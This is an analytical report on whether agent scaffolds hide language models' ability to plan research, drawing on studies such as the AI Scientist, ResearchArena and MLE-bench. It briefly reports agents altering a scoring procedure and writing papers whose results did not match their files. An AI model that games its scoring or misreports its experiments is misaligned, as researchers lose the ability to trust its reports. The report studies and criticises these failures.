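# Whether research-agent scaffolds hide AI models' ability to plan and choose research directions

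## How a scaffold could hide planning ability

An AI research agent is a program that reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next, with little human help. It is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Because the model can only produce text, developers add a scaffold (or harness), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn the model's output into actions. These agents have become good at running experiments but remain much weaker at choosing which ones are worth running. One possible explanation is that the models lack the judgement to choose well. Another is that they have this judgement but the scaffold gives them no occasion to use it.

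If scaffolds hide models' planning ability, tests of today's agents understate what the models can do, and better software around an existing model could produce a much better researcher. If the models themselves are poor at planning and choosing research directions, better scaffolds will mostly produce agents that carry out mediocre ideas more efficiently.

### One run from instruction to result

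Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a scaffold as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. A tool call is a request, in a format the software recognises, to do something such as open a file or start a program. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) adds that the scaffold structures the model's reasoning and planning, which is the function in dispute.

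*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could beat the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. One benchmark, PFDelta, concerns the flow of power through an electricity grid. The agent receives the original paper, the code, the training data, a working copy of the best published model, eight high-end GPUs and 12 hours. A short instruction tells it to improve the benchmark's error measure by designing, running and analysing experiments.

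In the run with Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold is Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It passes the instruction to the model, which replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. Across the benchmarks, Opus made an average of 338 tool calls per run. On PFDelta, it added the benchmark's own error measure to the training objective, tripled one weighting coefficient and changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network. When time ran out, a separate agent scored the best saved model on test data that the first agent had never seen. The error had fallen from 0.39 to 0.14, a 64.4% improvement.

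The model made all of those decisions, but the scaffold determined when the model could make them and what text was in the model's context at the time.

### What choosing a direction involves

Choosing a research direction means deciding which problem to work on, which approach to try, and when to give up on an approach. On PFDelta, the researchers had already chosen the problem, but the agent could adjust settings, swap in a different network, or change what the training optimised, and it could drop any of these at any point in the twelve hours. Most benchmarks also fix the problem and leave the approach open, so they offer evidence about how agents choose and abandon approaches, but almost none about how they choose problems.

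An agent's habit of giving up is hard to correct because the fix may cause other failures. METR (2024), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, published guidelines for getting a model's full performance out of it. The guidelines class both dropping an approach too easily and pursuing an unpromising one for too long as "tradeoffs", meaning failures that are easy to correct for one set of tasks but whose correction may do harm on another. For example, an instruction to persist would help an agent that quits early but hurt one that already spends too long on unpromising approaches.

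### Three suspected faults

Many scaffolds have no planning phase, a stage for comparing options before the agent commits to one. A simple example is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Fortune (2026), it consists of one file that the agent may edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. ReAct, a widely used general design, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, so any planning happens along the way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with a scaffold that has a planning phase, in which the model writes a plan without access to tools and then receives the plan in a fresh prompt to execute. The tasks were general-assistant questions, not research. Starace had predicted that planning would help on questions that involve reading files. It did not, though only sixteen questions were of that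 kind.

A scaffold could also hide planning ability by restricting ideation, the step in which an agent proposes what to try. Some scaffolds allow ideation only at the start. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first version of The AI Scientist, an early system for automating whole research projects, generates a batch of ideas up front and then works through each separately, so a result from one idea never informs another. Similarly, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of MLR-Copilot, a system that goes from an existing paper to new experiments, acknowledge that its stages run largely in sequence and that it needs a way to return from implementation to ideation. By contrast, the agent in *AIM* (2026) keeps a map of candidate ideas, estimates how promising each one is, runs some experiments on the most promising ones and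 some on neglected alternatives, and uses the results to propose new candidates.

Exploration may also end too early, depending on the search rule. Greedy search changes the current best solution and keeps the change only if the score improves, so the agent discards any idea that lowers the score at first, even if a few more steps would have raised it. Tree search keeps many partial solutions as branches and chooses which to extend next. Evolutionary search maintains a population of solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the weak.

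But an agent can stop exploring without any such rule. Zhong and colleagues saw agents produce varied ideas in the early rounds and then narrow their search. After finding in the first hour that some component helped, an agent would often spend the rest of the run tuning learning rates and random seeds around it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, typically committed within an hour to one long script and waited for it to finish. (Early commitment also appears in projects that last six days.) The instruction didn't require any of this. If the scaffold contributed, it did so by never prompting the agent to reconsider.

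### When more ideas help

The obvious fix for thin ideation is to ask for more ideas. If each idea a model proposes independently has a 10% chance of being good, the chance that ten ideas are all bad is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one good idea is about 65%. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, underlies pass@k, a standard measure of agent performance, which Anthropic describes as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts.

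The result depends heavily on the ideas being independent. If the ten ideas are ten wordings of one idea, they succeed or fail together and the chance remains 10%. If they are five independent ideas, each in two versions, the chance is 41%.

A good idea on the list is also no use to an agent that cannot recognise it. If one idea in ten is good, an agent that picks at random from ten different ideas succeeds 10% of the time, the same as if it had thought of only one. Modest judgement raises this only slightly. An agent that rejects half of the bad ideas and none of the good ones, then picks at random from the rest, chooses a good idea about 18% of the time, because 45 bad ideas remain for every 10 good ones. This is still far below the 65% chance that the list contains a good idea.

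Agents on scored benchmarks can get around this by trying several ideas and keeping the one that scores best. If the budget covers three full experiments, three independent ideas give a 27% chance of at least one success. This approach is only as reliable as the score. In a three-day run by Zhong and colleagues on a benchmark for forecasting forest carbon, Codex combined checkpoints from many models until the error on its validation data had fallen by 37%, but its error on the held-out test was 25% higher than the starting model's. Generating more ideas therefore helps only if the ideas vary and the agent can choose reliably among them. On research problems with no quick score, the agent has to rely on its own judgement to choose.

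### The two explanations

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better prompts or access to tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents it as a safeguard against underestimating models. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that brings out less than it can do. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists it among the reasons a pass rate alone can mislead.

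The under-elicitation hypothesis about research agents is that current models can choose good research directions but common scaffolds fail to draw out this ability. Zhong and colleagues lean somewhat towards this view, writing that the standard single-agent scaffolds in their own study "likely underelicit" the agents' capabilities. In software repair, *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around one older model, GPT-4o, on 300 programming issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the five together solved 184. Some of the difference of 37 is probably luck, because five attempts solve more issues than one even when the scaffold stays the same, as the formula above shows. The rest may be ability that the best scaffold concealed.

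The rival explanation is that the model lacks the judgement to choose well. Under the definition Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use, a model that has a capability would usually succeed if it tried. On the rival view, agents lack the capability because they do try to choose well but choose badly. Zhong and colleagues report some evidence for this view. In its reasoning, Claude Code repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has long been standard practice, as a creative breakthrough. An agent that cannot tell a routine trick from a new idea will not gain much from a longer list to choose from.

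METR's guidelines suggest a way to tell the explanations apart. They call a failure "spurious" if a small change to training or scaffolding would fix it across nearly all tasks, and "real" if it has no obvious fix. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to notice and correct a spurious bad habit. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, but the criterion is useful. For example, a lay observer could notice that an agent has spent six hours only tuning learning rates. Choosing which of its abandoned ideas it should have pursued instead takes expertise, so a failure to choose well looks real.

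### What would count as evidence

An experiment has to meet three conditions before an improved result shows that a scaffold was hiding an ability.

A comparison of scaffolds must keep the model and the budget the same. Starace found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, but the weakest scaffold, ReAct, also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. The difference therefore reflects the tools as well as the control loop. In a stricter comparison, Zou and colleagues ran six research agents on one model, with 100 experiments per run and a shared code editor, so that the agents differed only in how they decided what to try next.

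The change must also be content-free, meaning that it may alter how the agent works but may not give it ideas about the problem. A prompt may say "Compare three approaches before you choose", but not "Try putting the physical error into the training objective", because then the person who wrote the prompt has chosen the direction. METR draws the same line, and counts it as a real failure when an agent fails for lack of task-specific hints. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) makes a related distinction between open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, and heavily scaffolded tasks, which test whether it can execute and adapt one.

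Finally, the outcome must reflect the model's choice of research direction and not its coding skill, but scores mix the two. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved no usable model on its first run for seven of the 20 benchmarks, and the researchers repeated those runs until it did. If they had entered zeros, its average would have dropped for reasons unrelated to its ideas. It is better to compare an agent that can change the approach with one that can only tune settings. On PFDelta, Opus improved the result by 4.6% when it could only tune settings and by 64.4% when it was free to change the approach.

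Zhong and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to meeting all three conditions. They wrote three short documents of instructions, called skills, for the agents to load. The first has the agent review the literature before touching any code, sort its ideas into bold and safe ones, and run the bold ones first. The second covers experiment management, such as keeping every GPU busy. The third is an hourly checklist, which has the agent check whether it is designing creative experiments or merely tuning. With the skills, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

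The model, the GPUs and the hours stayed the same. None of the documents mentions a particular benchmark or field, but the literature review does bring in ideas from outside the model. Whether that disqualifies it is debatable, since human researchers also read and the agent did its own searching. The instructions on GPU use are a clearer problem because they could raise scores without any change in research direction. The agents received all three skills together, so the results cannot show how much of the doubling came from better choices.

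PFDelta is more informative because Zhong and colleagues ran Opus on it four times without skills. The improvements were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, and in the two best runs the agent found a non-obvious change to the training objective. The model could therefore reach the key idea under a plain scaffold about half the time, so a scaffold that only ran it twice and kept the better result would look like a considerable improvement in planning. With skills, the improvement was 91.0%, in a run where the agent also used its network's prediction as the starting point for solving the physical equations. That step partly reflects insight, but a standard solver finds the exact answer on grids this small, and the benchmark did not penalize the running time that solving the equations would add in practice.

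Zhong and colleagues blocked that approach in a harder version with a much larger grid, and gave the agents three days and all the skills. Codex found a fast way to combine the network with a solver and cut the error by 99.5%. Opus tried various architectures in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates. It had the hourly checklist throughout, so a missing reminder cannot explain why it stopped exploring.

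## The AI Scientist systems, from a batch of ideas to coordinated agents

The hourly checklist changed what Opus read but nothing else in its scaffold. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has made much larger changes to its own research agent, rebuilding it twice since 2024. All three versions take a project from an idea to a finished paper, but they differ in how the agent arrives at its ideas and in whether the result of one experiment can change what it tries next. The models inside them also improved a great deal over those two years, so a better paper from a later version doesn't show that the earlier scaffold was hiding its model's ability.

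### Version 1: fifty ideas, then the experiments

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts each run from a template, a small working program for one area of machine learning. People write the template and so choose the area. The model reads the code and a list of its earlier ideas, and is prompted to "come up with the next impactful and creative idea" that the code can support. It has to explain how the idea differs from the earlier ones, outline the experiments, and rate the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It can then revise the idea over three rounds. A run yields about 50 ideas, all written before the model runs any experiments.

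The system does little to select among ideas. For each one, the model searches an academic database and discards the idea if it overlaps too much with published work. The system then attempts all the remaining ideas. On a template for diffusion models (a kind of image generator, here reduced to drawing two-dimensional shapes), Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 49 of 51 ideas novel and completed 38 papers. It also rated its ideas generously. It gave 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty to an idea for a network that handles overall shape and fine detail in separate branches. An automated reviewer based on GPT-4o scored the resulting paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

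The agent can change its plan for an idea as results come in. It lists up to five experiments, takes notes after each one in the style of a lab journal, and re-plans before the next. For example, when the two-branch network did poorly at first, the agent reworked the component that balances the branches. But it couldn't use what it learned from one idea on the others. Lu and colleagues had designed a way to share results between ideas, by adding the review scores of finished papers to the list that the model reads before it proposes the next idea. They switched this off to run many ideas in parallel, and saw no drop in the average review score.

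This is a weak test of whether feedback between ideas matters, and it found no effect. The model would have received only a few numbers, with no explanation of what had worked and why. The automated reviewer's scores were also very noisy. They correlated at only 0.18 with the average of human reviewers' scores, though two human reviewers agreed even less, at 0.14. The test could easily have missed a modest improvement in the choice of ideas.

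The papers were mediocre. Those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, had average scores of 3.4 to 4.1 depending on the template, while accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, average about 6. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system often produces very similar ideas across runs and even across models, so 50 ideas may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

Outside criticism went further, and Sakana's own researchers now cite some of it. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) mention an independent evaluation by Joeran Beel and colleagues that found weak novelty checks, failed experiments and poorly supported manuscripts. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) lists a weak literature review among the faults that an independent evaluation found. A weak novelty check matters a lot in this design because it is the only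 step that decides which ideas get computing time. It is unclear whether the scaffold or the model is at fault. The scaffold allows ten searches and shows the abstracts of the top ten results for each, so the model may have seen too little, or it may have seen the overlapping paper and failed to recognise it.

### Version 2: a tree for each idea

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1 often did short-sighted research, running its experiments in a linear sequence. Version 2 drops the template. At the ideation stage, the model is prompted to think open-endedly about directions and hypotheses before any code is written, much as a researcher might when drafting an abstract or a grant proposal, and it can search the literature while forming the idea.

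The experiments then pass through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research agenda, and ablations, which remove or change one component to see what it contributed. Every stage uses tree search, where each node holds an experiment's plan, code, results and plots. The model writes several nodes in parallel, the system runs them, and some of the ones that crash go back to the model for debugging. A model then uses the scores, training curves and plots to pick the most promising of the nodes that didn't crash and extend them (best-first search). The best node at the end of a stage becomes the starting point of the next.

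The agent has far more room to explore, but only within one idea. The branches are different ways of carrying out that idea, and none of the four stages leads back to idea generation. In Version 2's best-known paper, for example, the agent tested whether penalising a network for changing its internal representation too sharply from one input to the next would help it learn to recombine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty didn't help and sometimes did harm. The agent had no route to a different idea, so it carried on and wrote up the failure. That didn't count against the paper, because it was for a workshop on negative results.

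The workshop was part of ICLR, another leading conference. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Its average score of 6.33 out of 10 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Sakana had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three met the standard of a main conference. They also found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data in the successful paper's code.

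People also made several key choices of direction. The model first produced about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed the prompt to steer it towards fields such as finance and public health, and got about 20 more. They picked three of these ideas, had the system run each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. The contribution notes in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the journal paper on versions 1 and 2, list authors who read many generated papers to select the submissions.

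Yamada and colleagues liken this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and point out that they could have submitted everything instead. The workshop's reviewers would then have done the selecting. The result shows that a pool of about 40 ideas contained one good enough for a workshop, but not that the model could have picked it out, which is the part of choosing a research direction that is in doubt.

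According to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the journal paper reports that paper quality, as judged by the automated reviewer, rises with newer models and with more test-time compute (more computation spent on each run). The improvement with newer models is some evidence that the model is the limiting factor, but newer models also write better code and prose, and the reviewer scores the whole paper. Zou and colleagues, whose comparison of six agents is discussed again below, scored both versions with a single model.

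### The Agentic Scientist: one idea per cycle

Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous research agents still have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they propose ideas close to what they already have. They also describe the agents' search as short-sighted hill-climbing, in which agents choose whichever step brings the best immediate improvement. The Agentic Scientist, which Sakana released in October 2026, is meant to address these problems and divides the work among many agents.

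A drafting agent turns a researcher's brief into a starting program, a scoring program and a specification of what the other agents may change. For the five tasks in their broadest comparison, the researchers prepared these by hand. A controller then runs a fixed number of cycles across parallel workers. In each cycle, an ideation agent reads the worker's past ideas and attempts, its best program, and short summaries of which directions look promising. The ideation agent is not allowed to run code. It writes a single idea, with a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a list of checks that the finished experiment must pass. An execution agent then writes and scores variants within a fixed budget and checks them against the list. After the last cycle, other agents run ablations on the best program and write the paper.

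The number of ideas therefore equals the number of cycles, which ranged from 20 to 50 in the main experiments. The ideation agent doesn't have to list candidates and choose among them, although its prompt tells it to log the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. Each new proposal comes after the results of the last one, so results can now change the direction of the work.

Two details still favour hill-climbing. A worker starts each cycle from its best program, which changes only when a correct variant gets a strictly higher score. An idea that lowers the score at first is recorded in a note, but the next cycle doesn't build on its code. The ideation prompt also ends with an instruction to choose "the most actionable next experiment" if the agent is uncertain, which probably favours small, safe steps.

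Even so, on one task the agent found a better approach. Doc-to-LoRA is a published method that converts a document into a small set of adjustments to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in its prompt. For a long document, the method makes a separate set for each chunk and merges them, which causes facts from different chunks to interfere with each other. The system, using Claude Opus 5, had 40 cycles to fix this. Redesigning the network, adding training objectives and merging the adjustments differently all left accuracy at 51.7% or below. Using the question to determine which chunk's adjustments to apply raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two refinements brought it to 98.0%. Tuning settings could not have achieved this. In the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to a perfect score while DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed below 50%, so the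 scaffold was not enough on its own.

A development version of the system also helped produce a paper that an artificial life conference accepted in 2026. The paper is weaker evidence about the system's ability to choose research directions, because human researchers picked the direction, the baseline and the benchmarks.

### What the ablations change

Lange and colleagues think their ablations suggest that reliable autonomy depends on how the agents are orchestrated as well as on the model. They ran them on a task in which the system improves a program for training a small mathematics model. The best run, with Claude Opus 4.7, raised accuracy from about 53% to 72% on the data that guided the search. On unseen test data, the best program scored 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the starting program. The agents achieved these gains by selecting, re-implementing and combining techniques already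 in the literature.

In one ablation, two workers matched a single worker's peak in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. Lange and colleagues suggest that larger groups may pursue similar small improvements. When another ablation cut two workers off from each other's conclusions and memory, the search slowed and the gap between the workers grew, but the final best scores did not differ significantly over three runs of each kind.

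They also swapped the model and the coding tool around it together. Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.7, faster and at a quarter of the cost, even after the researchers threw out programs in which it had altered the scoring procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions so strictly that it never tuned any settings after changing the algorithm, which held it back.

None of these ablations isolates planning. Changing the number of workers changes how many ideas run at once. Removing the shared memory still leaves each worker with its own history, its own ideation agent and the same prompt. Swapping the model changes everything the model does, including coding. All of the ablations keep the ideation step, so they can't show what it contributes. A test of its contribution would keep the model, budget and execution agent fixed, and have the ideation agent either write all 50 ideas before the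 first experiment or compare five candidates before committing to one.

The claim about orchestration has a similar gap, because Lange and colleagues did not give the same task and budget to a coding agent working without the controller, which would be the most direct test. The ablations support the narrower claim that passing findings between workers speeds up the search without clearly changing its final result.

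Lange and colleagues' broadest comparison covers 70 projects, with 14 pairings of a model and a coding tool on each of five tasks. When the model stayed the same, the choice of tool made only a minor difference to the papers' automated review scores. The choice of model mattered more. This counts a little against the idea that coding tools conceal ability. But every tool ran within the same orchestration and received the same ideation prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about planning. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures captures how novel an idea is, so it is unclear whether the new design widened the ideation radius at all.

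### ResearchArena: short guidelines and a plain coding agent

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a plain coding agent with an elaborate system. Its scaffold, ResearchArena, gives the agent a topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, and a short guideline for each stage of the work. Claude Code (on Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5) each worked on 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers in total.

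The ideation guideline instructs the agent to read the newest papers first, look for gaps, generate candidate ideas and check the literature before committing to one. If the idea already exists and leaves no room for improvement, the agent generates more. A second guideline requires a detailed experiment plan. The guidelines are close to content-free, because they specify what each stage must deliver and give general research advice but let the agent choose the problem within the topic. They do include a planning phase, so if ResearchArena matches a purpose-built system, it may show that an agent can do without a team of specialised agents, but it would not show that an agent can do without planning.

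The only purpose-built system in the comparison was FARS, a closed multi-agent system from the company Analemma. None of Sakana's systems were included. An automated reviewer from Stanford, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, FARS's 5.06, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. Claude Code's average fell between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR. The papers from ResearchArena cost about $9 each, compared with a reported $1,040 for FARS.

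On cost alone this is a striking result for simple scaffolds, but the scores deserve little weight. The systems ran on different models, and the Stanford reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones. Its scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. When Zhang and colleagues had the three agents review the papers with access to the code and logs, the average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. FARS's papers did not go through this second review, so Claude Code's lead over FARS may not be real. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

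The weakest point for every agent was the rigour of its experiments. In 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's, the results or methods in the paper did not match the files. Many experiments were also too small to support a conclusion. The agents knew their hardware and time limits when they wrote their plans, but 18% to 33% of projects, depending on the agent, departed from the plan or from the paper's own description, so requiring a plan evidently doesn't make an agent plan realistically. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per project, and had the highest rate of such mismatches.

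The study gives less evidence about whether the agents chose good problems. The human inspectors chose to check integrity rather than novelty, so only AI reviewers judged novelty. But the agents did choose very different kinds of project. Codex mostly wrote empirical studies (87% of its papers), Kimi Code mostly proposed new methods (79%), and Claude Code split almost evenly between the two. All three had the same topics and guidelines, so the difference must come from the models or their coding tools.

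Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents were limited by computing power. They reran the eight topics that need GPUs on faster H100 chips (the paper gives one chip in one place and eight in another). The average score from the reviewers who saw the code fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the agents are limited by their ability to design experiments, not by compute.

However, this rerun used only Codex, which had the least use for extra hardware. It planned fewer than six experiments per project and often presented its work as a pilot study. The result is also compatible with the journal paper's finding that more test-time compute improves quality. In Sakana's system, extra computation can allow more search, whereas a faster chip only shortens the experiments an agent has already decided to run.

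## Tree search and variety of ideas in Kaggle competitions

Reviewers disagree so much about automated research papers that small differences between scaffolds are hard to detect. Machine-learning competitions avoid this problem because every entry gets a numerical score. Researchers can change one part of a scaffold, run the agent hundreds of times and measure the difference. They often do this on *MLE-bench*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle competitions.

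The agent receives a competition's description and training data, usually has 24 hours, and submits predictions for a hidden test set. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal on the human leaderboard. A bronze requires finishing in the top 10% of a competition with 1,000 or more teams, but only in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250. Many studies use MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 of the easier competitions.

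### AIDE's loop of draft, debug and improve

OpenAI's best result in its original tests was a medal rate of 16.9%, with the model o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, describe AIDE as the base of most later agents for the benchmark. It searches through complete programs using three operations:

- **Draft:** the model writes a short plan and a program that carries it out.
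- **Debug:** the model gets a crashed program back with the error message and repairs it.
- **Improve:** the model makes exactly one measurable change to a working program, such as a new input feature or a different network.

AIDE collects a few drafts, repairs those that crash, and then keeps applying Improve to the program with the best validation score, measured on held-out training data. When time runs out, it submits the program with the best score.

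The model proposes every change, but AIDE's code decides which program to change. The code always picks the current best, so the search is greedy even though AIDE stores its programs as a tree.

### Separating the search policy from the operators

To test whether the greedy rule was holding agents back, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) split the scaffold into two parts in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. The search policy chooses which program to work on next. The operators, which are mostly prompts to the model, write and edit programs. In their system, AIRA, researchers can replace either part and keep the other.

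They compared greedy search with two alternatives. Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c · √( ln N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )

Here v is the child and u is its parent. Q(v) is the average score so far of v and its descendants, N is the number of visits, and ε is a small constant. The second term is larger for branches the search has visited less often, and c sets the weight of that term.

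Suppose the parent has had 20 visits and c is 0.25, the researchers' usual setting. One child averages 0.80 over 15 visits and another averages 0.70 over 4. Their values are 0.80 + 0.112 = 0.912 and 0.70 + 0.216 = 0.916, so the search chooses the second child, which has a lower average but has been explored less. With c at zero, it would have chosen the first.

The other alternative is evolutionary search, in which the model either improves a single program or combines two.

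Both policies use arithmetic on scores to determine when to leave one approach and return to another, which is part of choosing a direction. If they raised the medal rate, that would show that the scaffold supplied a useful rule for switching, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model knew when to switch.

AIRA's new operators come closer to elicitation. The prompts ask first for a simple idea and later for more complex ones. When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only the earlier attempts that branched from the same point, whereas AIDE shows it a summary of all earlier attempts. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning, and the model wrote about twice as much text. These changes add almost no content, since the prompts mention stock Kaggle techniques such as combining several models but give no hints about a particular competition.

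### What the operators and the search policy contributed

With DeepSeek R1 and 20 runs per competition, the best pairing, tree search with the new operators, raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from AIDE's 39.6% to 47.7%. When Toledo and colleagues changed only the operators and kept greedy search, the rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5% (their two figures for AIDE differ slightly). The operators therefore account for nearly six of the eight points, and tree search for about two, which is roughly ten medals in 440 attempts.

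Even those two points are doubtful. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, tree search and greedy search had similar medal rates. With AIDE's old operators, neither tree search nor evolutionary search brought any real gain at any value of c. In a 90-hour version of the experiment, tree search and greedy search improved at a similar pace until about hour 50. Tree search then began to overfit, favouring programs that did well on the validation data but not on the test data. Greedy search kept improving to a peak of about 53% before it declined too.

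The computing environment mattered more than either part. When Toledo and colleagues ran their version of AIDE with o1-preview in AIRA's environment, it earned medals in 45.9% of attempts, compared with the 35.2% OpenAI had reported, although nothing about the agent's ideas had changed. Readers who compare published agents that ran on different systems can easily mistake this kind of gain for better planning.

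Agents also missed many medals because they had written a medal-winning program but submitted a different one. If they had submitted the program in their tree with the best test score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. The scaffold makes the final choice by validation score alone, so these losses aren't the model's fault. A follow-up system, *AIRA₂* (2026), uses a more reliable evaluation procedure, several GPUs at once, and operators that can investigate and debug over many steps. On 30 of the competitions, its average percentile rank rose from 81.5% at 24 hours to 83.1% at 72 hours.

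An agent could also compare candidates before running any of them, but general-purpose models seem bad at predicting results. Ko and colleagues asked models to read a program and predict its output. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 5% of the true validation score for only 18.6% of programs, while a simple baseline that looked up past results for the same competition did so for 55.2%. The baseline had an advantage because the model had no such records. Predicting an exact score is also harder than deciding which of two programs is better.

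Ko and colleagues then trained a small model on nearly 500,000 logged programs from 17 competitions, and it was 78.1% accurate on new programs. When the agent used it to screen four candidates at each step, average performance rose by up to 22.1%. Here the scaffold supplied an ability, because the screening model had learned from earlier attempts at the same competitions.

### Measuring the variety of ideas

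AIRA also prompts models to write drafts that differ from one another. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether this variety helps. It analyses 11,000 runs on the full benchmark, with six models and two scaffolds, AIDE and AIRA. The runs took 264,000 GPU hours.

They looked at the first ideas in each run, at most five, and recorded which type of model the agent planned to train. They measured variety by Shannon entropy,

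H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use architecture i. Suppose an agent proposes three convolutional networks (the standard older design for images), one transformer and one set of decision trees. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits. Five convolutional networks would give 0 bits, and five different architectures 2.32.

The scaffold affected the variety of ideas. When o3 ran in AIDE, two kinds of architecture, decision trees and convolutional networks, made up 70% of its first ideas, whereas in AIRA four kinds made up a similar share. This is good evidence that o3 could propose a wider range of approaches than it did in AIDE.

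Agents with higher entropy won medals at higher rates. But the agents fell into two clusters. Those built on o3 and OpenAI's two open-weight models had more varied ideas and won more medals, while those built on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM were lower on both. The stronger models may simply have been better at everything, including writing code that runs. Zou and colleagues also saw a correlation in the first version of FML-bench, but not in the 2026 version.

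The entropy measure has another weakness if, as the description suggests, it pools ideas from all the competitions. An agent that proposed five convolutional networks for an image contest and five sets of decision trees for a spreadsheet contest would score 1 bit, despite having no variety within either contest. A second measure avoids this problem by counting the different architectures among the first five ideas in a single run. The stronger group averaged 3.5 and the weaker group 2.8, so the correlation doesn't depend on pooling.

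### Reducing variety on purpose

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran AIRA with DeepSeek R1 on MLE-bench Lite, ten times per competition, and changed the prompts for half of the agents. They removed the request for different ideas and the steps from simple to complex, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. With the changed prompts, the share of competitions in which the agent's first ideas used no more than two architectures rose from 40% to 70%, as intended.

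The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and by 8.4 points with tree search. By comparison, the full set of new operators had raised AIRA's medal rate about six points above AIDE's.

About half of the drop came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use a language model called T5, could not get it to run in time, and often submitted nothing valid. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to use instead. There were 22 competitions in total, so the medal rate must have fallen by around 40 points in these two, compared with about four points in the other twenty.

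Variety therefore helped partly by protecting against bad coding, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues recognise. They expect this benefit to shrink as models get better at writing code. They think variety may then matter more for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment can't settle this.

The experiment also tested only a reduction in variety. A scaffold that asks for similar ideas does worse, but few developers would ask for that. To show that ordinary scaffolds hide an ability, an experiment would have to increase variety beyond the usual level and find an improvement. Audran-Reiss and colleagues came closest when they removed the variety prompts and changed the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The medal rate stayed the same. They suspect that temperature also affects other things, such as coding, so this result is hard to interpret.

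### Novelty without working code

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores the novelty of an agent's method separately from its performance. The benchmark contains 18 problems from science, engineering and machine-learning contests. Performance gain is the agent's score minus the best known score. For novelty, GPT-5 compares the agent's method with each known solution on six aspects, and the distance to the closest one becomes a score from 0 to 100.

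AIDE and two other scaffolds, MLAB and CodeAct, were tested on ten of the problems with the same model, DeepSeek-v3.1. No agent beat the best human result on any of them. MLAB had the highest average novelty, at 57, followed by CodeAct at 55 and AIDE at 47. MLAB also came closest to the best known scores, falling short by 45% on average, compared with 64% for AIDE and 69% for CodeAct.

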